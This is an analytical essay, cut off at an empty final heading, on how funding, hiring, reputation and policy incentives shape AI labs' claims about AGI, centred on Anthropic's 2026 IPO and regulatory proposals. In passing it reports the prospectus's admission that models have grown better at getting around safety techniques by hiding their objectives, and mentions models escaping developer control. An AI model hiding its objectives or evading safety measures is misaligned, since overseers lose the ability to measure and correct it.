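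Regulators have also pursued "AI washing", which *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes as companies adopting an AI label with little or no AI behind it. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. A year later, American prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They allege that workers in the Philippines were completing purchases that he told investors were automated. These cases concern what a product did at the time, which investigators can check. A lab could face similar charges for inventing a benchmark result, but not for sincerely predicting AGI by 2028.

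### What investors read and what interviewers hear

OpenAI warned its early investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. In doing so, it lowered expectations of a return while also telling investors that AGI might transform the economy. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a listing, so there is no public prospectus to compare with what Altman and Brockman say in interviews.

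Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement on October 26, 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

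Those are remarkable things to tell people who are about to buy shares, but they are milder than what the company's leaders say elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while the warnings Nolan quotes include no number. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

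The filing makes bolder claims about what AI will do for AI research. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Its co-founder Jack Clark had already told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. The filing and the interviews agree on this point. Because the filing exposes Anthropic to lawsuits, it is better evidence than the interviews that the company believes its claims, though not better evidence that they are true.

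Amodei's public remarks and Anthropic's prospectus point in different directions on slowing down. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but had in effect said "maybe let's only drive at 90" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Viewers could easily have concluded that Anthropic was already holding itself back. The prospectus commits it to much less. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will carry out the rest of its "pacing" plan only if the whole industry does. For investors, the prospectus is the better guide to whether Anthropic would give up revenue for safety.

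However, companies list risks partly because an investor who was warned has a weaker legal claim later, so a long list isn't an admission. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. That is a fair criticism of the disclosure rules, which exist to protect investors.

### The case that it is hype

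Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts money because nobody can check the promise. Ordinary hype runs for a few years and ends in disappointment when the product falls short. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified point, so it never clearly fails. The uncertainties the paper lists include what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth. By contrast, a company that promises a new kind of insulin would find a failed trial hard to explain away.

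Venture capital suits this kind of promise. A fund that backs twenty companies can lose everything on nineteen and still profit if the last one returns fifty times its money, so its managers look for enormous returns and can tolerate a high risk of failure. Belsunces Gonçalves goes further, arguing that the result is a political programme that puts private companies in charge of the future.

*AI's False Gods* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a related argument about computing. It argues that the promise of AGI has a "market-preserving function" because it justifies spending that only a few companies can afford, which protects them from competitors. It argues that warnings of extinction have the same effect, because they imply that a machine capable of ending the world must be very valuable. It also cites the US government's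 Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent a billion dollars on broad promises about AI and fell short of its own goals.

Both works explain well why a vague promise can survive criticism. Neither measures how much money the promise brought in, or compares labs that talk about AGI with labs that don't. AI Now overstates its case when it says companies "constantly" claim that AGI is weeks or months away, since the claim it quotes is "as little as two years". Its doubts about the technology have also held up poorly. It dismissed FrontierMath as a test of closed questions, but AI has since solved nearly all of the hardest tier and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some of the promises can now be checked, such as Clark's forecast, which gives a date.

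A more concrete complaint is about timing. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on June 1, 2026. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about models that could build their own successors and the danger of losing control of them. In it, Anthropic said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and urged the industry to prepare for a pause, as Fortune (2026) reported. An article in the Miami Herald observed that the safety message and the growth machine "run on the same calendar". The essay certainly reached investors at a useful moment, but Anthropic publishes something about AI risk most months, so an essay would have appeared near almost any filing date.

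### Three replies

Defenders of the labs answer that professional investors are not easily fooled. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) drew up a scorecard for it. PitchBook gave Anthropic's governance 8.0, with a range of 5.5 to 8.5 depending on what the filing revealed, and planned to mark the company down if it had no credible plan for using several computing suppliers after 2029. These judgments don't depend on how anyone feels about superintelligence. The fall from $2 trillion also shows that investors refused to pay whatever price the story suggested.

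This defence fits private funding rounds better than the IPO. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and few of them will have read the 94 pages of risks. Professionals can also buy shares they consider overpriced if they expect to sell them to someone more hopeful. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, which made a quick profit likely whatever the buyers thought of AGI.

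Revenue is a better reply to the charge that labs live on hype. CFG's guide, whose figures date from 2024 and early 2025, put OpenAI's value at 46 times its revenue, against about 12 for software companies in general. OpenAI then expected $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024. Its annual rate is now more than thirteen times that, so even at $1.25 trillion it is worth about 25 times its revenue. If hype alone were driving its value, that ratio would have risen. The growth shows that customers find today's models useful, and it makes the labs' plans for the next few years easier to believe. It doesn't show that AGI is near, because a very good coding assistant would bring in the same money. OpenAI's missed projections also show that a lab can be badly wrong about its own sales three months ahead, and sales are far easier to predict than AGI.

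The third reply is that warning of extinction would be an odd sales pitch. In the weeks before Anthropic's IPO, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, spoke publicly about the risk from future systems. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that no bank selling shares on that scale wants such a headline, and that companies "spend money suppressing it". AI Now would answer that the headline advertises the product's power. But if fear sold shares, Anthropic should have emphasised the danger most during the sale in November. Instead, Amodei pitched investors an "age of miracles", and the company toned down the danger in its prospectus. Anthropic evidently thought that hope would sell better, so its warnings are probably not meant mainly for investors. The warnings could still help the company with other audiences, such as recruits and governments.

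### Reasons to play AGI down

Commercial interests sometimes give labs a reason to make more modest claims about AGI. Customers may hesitate to build their business on a supplier that calls its own product a threat to humanity, or one that says it will soon be able to do their work. Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the company's risks. In it, Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus also raises the possibility of nationalisation, which a lab would invite by announcing that it had built AGI.

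Liability is another reason. A company that has described its product as capable of catastrophe will find it hard to tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable, so its lawyers will prefer that executives talk about productivity. Insurance may not help, since according to the prospectus the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Borrowing has a similar effect. Suppose the imaginary lab, worth $10 trillion if it builds AGI and $300 billion if it fails, owes $200 billion. Its lenders are repaid the same amount either way. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 15% adds $485 billion to the expected value of the shareholders' stake and nothing to that of the lenders, who want to hear about signed contracts and steady customers. As lenders fund more of the AI build-out, executives will have to describe AI as a dependable business more often, even if they still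 tell shareholders that it is about to change everything.

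## How do reputation and recruitment shape what labs say about AGI?

Labs need researchers as well as investors. Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, and the best of them can work almost anywhere. Many want to work on the strongest models, and many want to believe their work will do good. A lab can therefore recruit more easily if it seems both close to AGI and responsible, whether or not it is.

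A lab that seems close to AGI can hire researchers for less. Suppose a researcher would give up $50 million in pay to have worked at the lab that builds AGI first. If the researcher thinks one lab has a 30% chance of being first and a rival has a 10% chance, the favourite can offer up to $10 million less and still hire them. But researchers are harder to fool than most investors, because they can judge technical results and often have former colleagues at the rival lab.

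### What researchers want

In July 2025, Meta began hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with offers of up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Sam Altman spoke of "$100 million signing bonuses", but Fortune (2025) notes that other reports dispute whether the offers included such bonuses.

Meta had approached more than 100 OpenAI employees by August and hired at least ten, as Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*. People familiar with the matter told them that those who refused thought OpenAI was closest to AGI, preferred a smaller company, and didn't want their work to end up in a product driven mainly by advertising. This is fairly direct evidence that a reputation for being close to AGI helps a lab keep its staff, though the sources are unnamed and OpenAI would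 want this account published.

Andrew Tulloch's career shows that motives can be mixed. OpenAI tried to hire him in 2016, when he earned $800,000 a year at Facebook and OpenAI was offering recruits $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus. He worried about the pay cut and stayed at Facebook. He joined OpenAI seven years later, after ChatGPT became a hit, and then left to co-found the startup Thinking Machines. In 2025 he turned down a Meta package that Jin and Hagey put at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, a description Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". He joined Meta that October, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement*.

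Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that researchers also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own approach. Some expect AI to automate part of their work and weaken their bargaining power. Someone who thinks AGI is near therefore has a reason to take the highest offer now, so a move for money doesn't show that a researcher has stopped believing in AGI.

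### Who keeps their staff

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many recent hires stayed at each lab. The data company Zeki tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and Nolan (2026) published its findings in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Lab | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
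| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, but fast growth raises a company's hires per departure even if its staff are no more loyal. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year (152 / 21) and OpenAI about 21 (97 / 4.7). If Anthropic had lost staff at OpenAI's rate, it would have made about 8 hires per departure instead of 22. Growth therefore explains some of the difference, but Anthropic's staff also seem to leave less often.

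Anthropic's staff may stay because they believe in its mission. According to OODA Loop, Amodei said staff were staying even though he refused to match Meta's offers, which he said would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. Staff may also stay for the money, since Anthropic's valuation rose almost ninefold between the summer of 2025 and its IPO, and employees who leave usually forfeit unvested shares. The two reasons can't be separated using the retention figures.

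Google DeepMind's decline shows how quickly a lab can lose its appeal. Its hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to two. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Pay must have mattered as well as model strength, or OpenAI would have attracted more of them than Meta. At two hires per departure, DeepMind still gained about 31 language-model specialists for every 19 it lost. Zeki reports a net loss because these specialists were 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, but comparing those shares is misleading when joiners outnumber leavers.

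Five current and former employees told Nolan that the causes of the departures included money from rivals, the prospect of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Talk of AGI appeals to such people mainly as a promise of open-ended research.

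### Famous results as a substitute for judgement

Few people can judge a proof in number theory, but anyone can understand that a famous problem had gone unsolved. News of a solution therefore spreads much further than a benchmark score. It can also lead people to assume that a model that solved such a problem can do almost anything.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Mark Sellke had been more careful, writing that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the stronger claim.

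The list belonged to Thomas Bloom, whose website tracks more than a thousand of Erdős's problems. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that he didn't personally know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. OpenAI's rivals also reacted. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked OpenAI with a pun (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had found existing papers (Particle, *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*).

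Finding papers that a specialist has missed is useful, but it takes a different skill from proving something new. AI has since shown that second skill too. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI has solved major open problems, including, in early September 2026, one of the biggest in mathematics. Weil's post was false about GPT-5, but it was roughly right as a hint of what AI would soon do.

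Mathematicians therefore made a different complaint a week after that breakthrough. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that AI companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. A company that only wants the answer can get a solution without new ideas. The signatories also complain that labs rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

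Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the original statement within a week. It also includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. This is a good answer to the worry that AI proofs will be too long or strange, but it doesn't address the complaint about haste, which labs could fix by waiting a few weeks.

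Success on famous problems can mislead people who are judging claims about AGI. A lab gets a headline for solving a problem that people have heard of, so it will choose such problems for its best model. The public will hear about the successes but not about how the same model does at ordinary work.

Anthropic's biology result, unlike a proof, raised the question of who had done the work. In September 2026 the company said about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers the dispute that followed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with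 Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them.

Other laboratories can check whether the enzyme system exists and what it does, but to check how much of the search was Claude's idea, they would need the instructions staff gave the agents and a record of the leads staff told them to drop. Yet the agents' independence is what would make the discovery a step towards AGI. Outsiders should give more credit to a lab that publishes those records than to one that only describes a discovery as led by AI.

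### Safety as part of the brand

A reputation for safety helps a lab recruit people who fear AGI as well as people who want to build it. *The State of AI* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation, then resigned over the risks. A critic's post, excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to *appear* to share its staff's values because it wants to retain its staff. Even if the critic is right about the motive, that pressure gives staff some power over the company's actions, at least those they can see.

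*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, made the sharpest attack on this reputation on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the Center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

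*AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. James Maynard and Peter Scholze, who had signed the mathematicians' declaration in September, also signed. Such a wide coalition is hard to dismiss as one faction's grievance, but its members probably had different reasons for signing. An accelerationist may resent Anthropic's calls for regulation, while a safety researcher may resent the AI race. A few signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

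Anthropic had set out its general defence three weeks earlier, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the company's board. Mowshowitz doubts that this guarantees much, because the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote through a special share, can overrule the trust if employees agree. On the race, Anthropic again answers that it can't risk falling behind or slowing down alone.

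That argument answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well. A company can sincerely believe a technology is dangerous and still prefer to build it before someone less careful does, although a company that only wanted to win would say the same. The argument is a weaker defense of the dropped commitments. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, which was valuable precisely because it applied even if rivals kept going.

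None of this shows that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI or xAI. The organisers say all of them are racing, and that they singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company. Other labs may learn from attacks like this one to promise less, since a lab can't break a promise to pause if it never made one.

A lab can also lose business because of its reputation for safety. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit all lawful uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is still fighting this in court, as Nolan reports. Anthropic tells investors that its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc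 (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Refusing a government customer is a costlier signal than publishing an essay, though it too may have helped Anthropic recruit.

### Who corrects exaggeration

Bloom could refute Weil's claim because it was specific and the relevant papers were public. Rivals were glad to help spread the correction, since OpenAI had just embarrassed itself in front of the small pool of people they all hire from. Nobody has measured how many hires a lab loses through such a mistake. But labs now want to hire mathematicians, and a mathematician who saw the post would have reason to check OpenAI's next announcement more carefully.

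Rivals are a much weaker check on claims that they all make. Google DeepMind gains when people learn that GPT-5 didn't solve ten problems. It would gain little if people learned that AGI is further away than the whole industry says, because its own recruits would hear the same bad news. Competitors therefore most readily correct claims about who is ahead, while a shared exaggeration about how close AGI is could last for years.

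Employees can correct those shared claims because they see the unreleased models and failed experiments, but labs can make this harder. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and the Financial Times reported that researchers found it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in the lab's products. Employees who own shares have another reason to keep quiet, since someone with $10 million in a lab's stock would lose $1 million if a frank remark lowered the price by 10%.

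Amodei has reportedly worried about people joining Anthropic for the money. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company now asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted to answering that they would not be happy. They could easily have said the opposite, and some applicants already pay more than $4,000 for coaching on how to get hired.

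## How does policy shape what labs say about AGI?

A government can offer a frontier lab cheap electricity, contracts and protection from foreign competitors, or it can stop the lab from releasing a model. What it does depends partly on what its officials believe about AGI, and they learn much of that from the labs. Officials in Washington hear three main accounts: that AGI is near and dangerous, that America must build it before China does, and that AI is an ordinary technology that needs no special rules. Each account helps some companies and hurts others, whether or not it is true.

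### Who gains from each account

If AGI is near and dangerous, governments have good reason to require tests, audits and limits on training. Labs that already have large safety teams can meet such rules most cheaply, and outside evaluators would get more work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics read Anthropic's June 2026 warning as a way to draw regulators' attention while it kept racing. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

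Critics also say that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms such as fraud and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Legislators have limited time, however, so a bill about catastrophe could still displace one about scams.

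Warning about danger can also backfire on a lab, because officials may treat its products as dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security but did not explain the threat.

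The race with China supports a different set of policies. Subsidies, faster power connections and lighter rules help most American labs. Chip export controls also help them by slowing Chinese competitors, but reduce Nvidia's sales. Limits on Chinese open-weight models would protect American labs that sell closed models but hurt American startups that build on the Chinese ones. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium on AI, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that the AI bill due for a vote that week was about who pays for electricity infrastructure.

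The ordinary-technology account benefits startups, their investors and anyone who publishes model weights, because special rules would hurt them most. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council and co-founded a venture capital firm, told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He prefers product liability to government approval. But ordinary law isn't always lenient. Europe's strict product-liability rules start on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful.

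Liability also works poorly for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1.75 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab's expected loss is at most $17.5 billion, so the lab could profit from taking the risk even if the expected damage to everyone else is far larger than its gain.

### What senators heard about AGI

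*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, most of them about three lines long, by theme. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies serve the national interest by building it.

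Witnesses presented AGI largely as a future source of wealth and cures, and they never agreed on a firm definition of even AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cash value of achieving AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the American stock market.

Senators repeated some of the witnesses' claims with less uncertainty. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but when discussing a pause he said, "I don't think it's going to happen".

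These examples show that senators repeated the labs' claims, but not that the labs had persuaded them. Leach doesn't count how often each theme came up or compare the hearings with others that had fewer industry witnesses. Leach reports that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but also that 21 people testified. If ten of the 21 witnesses were from industry, they made up slightly under half, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented industry.

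Leach also says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed AI or limited its developers' power, but Altman said at the first hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Blumenthal later proposed a licensing scheme with Senator Josh Hawley. The paper's point about inevitability is stronger, because a senator who believes that nobody can stop AGI will discuss how to supervise it without ever discussing whether a few companies should be building it.

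Industry influence also doesn't easily explain Russell's figure, which was the most extravagant in the hearings. He is an academic who had signed a call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Many people who want to slow AGI down believe its payoff would be enormous.

### Amodei's five measures

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. A rule can do this even if it costs those companies money, as long as it costs their competitors more. Critics can examine a detailed case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five elements for a federal law on frontier AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published it on November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

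Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal use. Evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the same access as employees. For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later models. The last element is pacing the frontier as a whole, for instance by blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching progress in safety.

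Nobody has published a full estimate of the costs. Judging from the measures' wording and what the labs already do, they would fall roughly like this:

| Measure | Anthropic | Large rivals | Smaller and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Low, since it already writes them | Low to moderate | Heavy for their size, if the law covers them |
| Outside tests, with power to block | Fees and delays; a blocked model could cost billions | Similar | Similar fees on much less revenue |
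| Embedded evaluators | Low, since it already has them | Higher for labs without them | Heavy for a small team |
| 60–90 day wait | High | High | Low, unless they reach the frontier |
| Limits at capability levels | High if safety work falls behind | High | Highest for open-weight labs near the frontier |

Open-weight developers would have particular trouble with testing and capability limits. A company that sells access to a closed model can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't recall them, and users can remove many of the safeguards. An evaluator would therefore have to judge the model by what it could do without those safeguards.

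The suspicion of regulatory capture is most plausible for risk assessments and embedded evaluators, because Anthropic already pays for both. It is least plausible for the waiting period, because Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that builds its successors, and few labs would lose more from being unable to use a new model in research. Still, a wait that applied to all American labs could help the leaders by making it harder for a domestic rival to overtake them with a sudden burst of AI-driven research.

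Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version of the rules. Lotz reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

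How much time these steps would buy is a separate matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period when AI takes over AI research:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
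|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

According to the same model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, which makes up for much of the lost time. The delay could still be expensive for Anthropic, because an AI model released six weeks late earns no revenue from customers in those weeks.

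Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after dipping below their offer price the week before. Other news may also have moved the price, but the rise gives little reason to think the proposals are a costly signal.

### Sacks's charge and the replies

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He argued that a lab that sells one family of models can spread the cost over billions in revenue, but the many small companies that make custom models for businesses can't.

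The objection depends heavily on where the law sets its compute threshold. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic treated any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use. A rough calculation shows why startups worry. If each chip performs a third of 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations take 8.3 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million. A model at 10^27 would cost about $1.7 billion. If compliance cost $5 million in either case, it would add about 30% to a startup's bill for training the smaller model and 0.3% to a large lab's bill for the larger one.

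Amodei's answer is a revenue test, though the draft's compute threshold doesn't include one. Lawfare notes that he has praised California and New York for applying their heaviest duties only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them. Investors and large customers might ask for the same paperwork anyway, and a startup that expects to grow has to prepare for it. A revenue test would still remove most of the direct cost in the example above.

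The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. In October, Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. Even the threshold that Sacks considers too low would not cover a model as capable as Kimi K2 Thinking.

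The better evidence for Sacks is a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in private, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

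The condition on fees removes only the most obvious conflict of interest, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to go easy on the lab. The word "imminent" also matters, because officials might have strong evidence that a model was dangerous without being able to show that harm was about to happen.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill after safety advocates reacted angrily. In its defence, Anthropic said the draft reflected a framework it had promoted since June.

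Amodei's November essay is tougher. It would let the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", and the passages on that power don't mention 50 victims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights two of its other positions, that states should mostly be free to pass stronger laws and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally oppose both. But the essay isn't legislation, so Anthropic's next draft bill will be a better test of its intentions.

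Support from inside the labs also counts against the idea that executives invented the danger for Congress. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees in July 2026, called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It appeared six weeks before Amodei's first essay on the subject. Many employees at these companies own shares and could lose money in a real slowdown. But asking for tools risks much less than asking for an immediate halt, so the letter is better evidence of how widespread the concern is than of how much the signatories would sacrifice.

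In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei complains that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. That support has so far produced few results in Washington. VandeHei and Allen report that no new law had passed eleven weeks after the September essay, although the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, finds that politicians increasingly see AI leaders as a liability.

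That could soon change, because members of the new Congress want stricter rules. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will produce a light-touch compromise.

### What the labs have lobbied for

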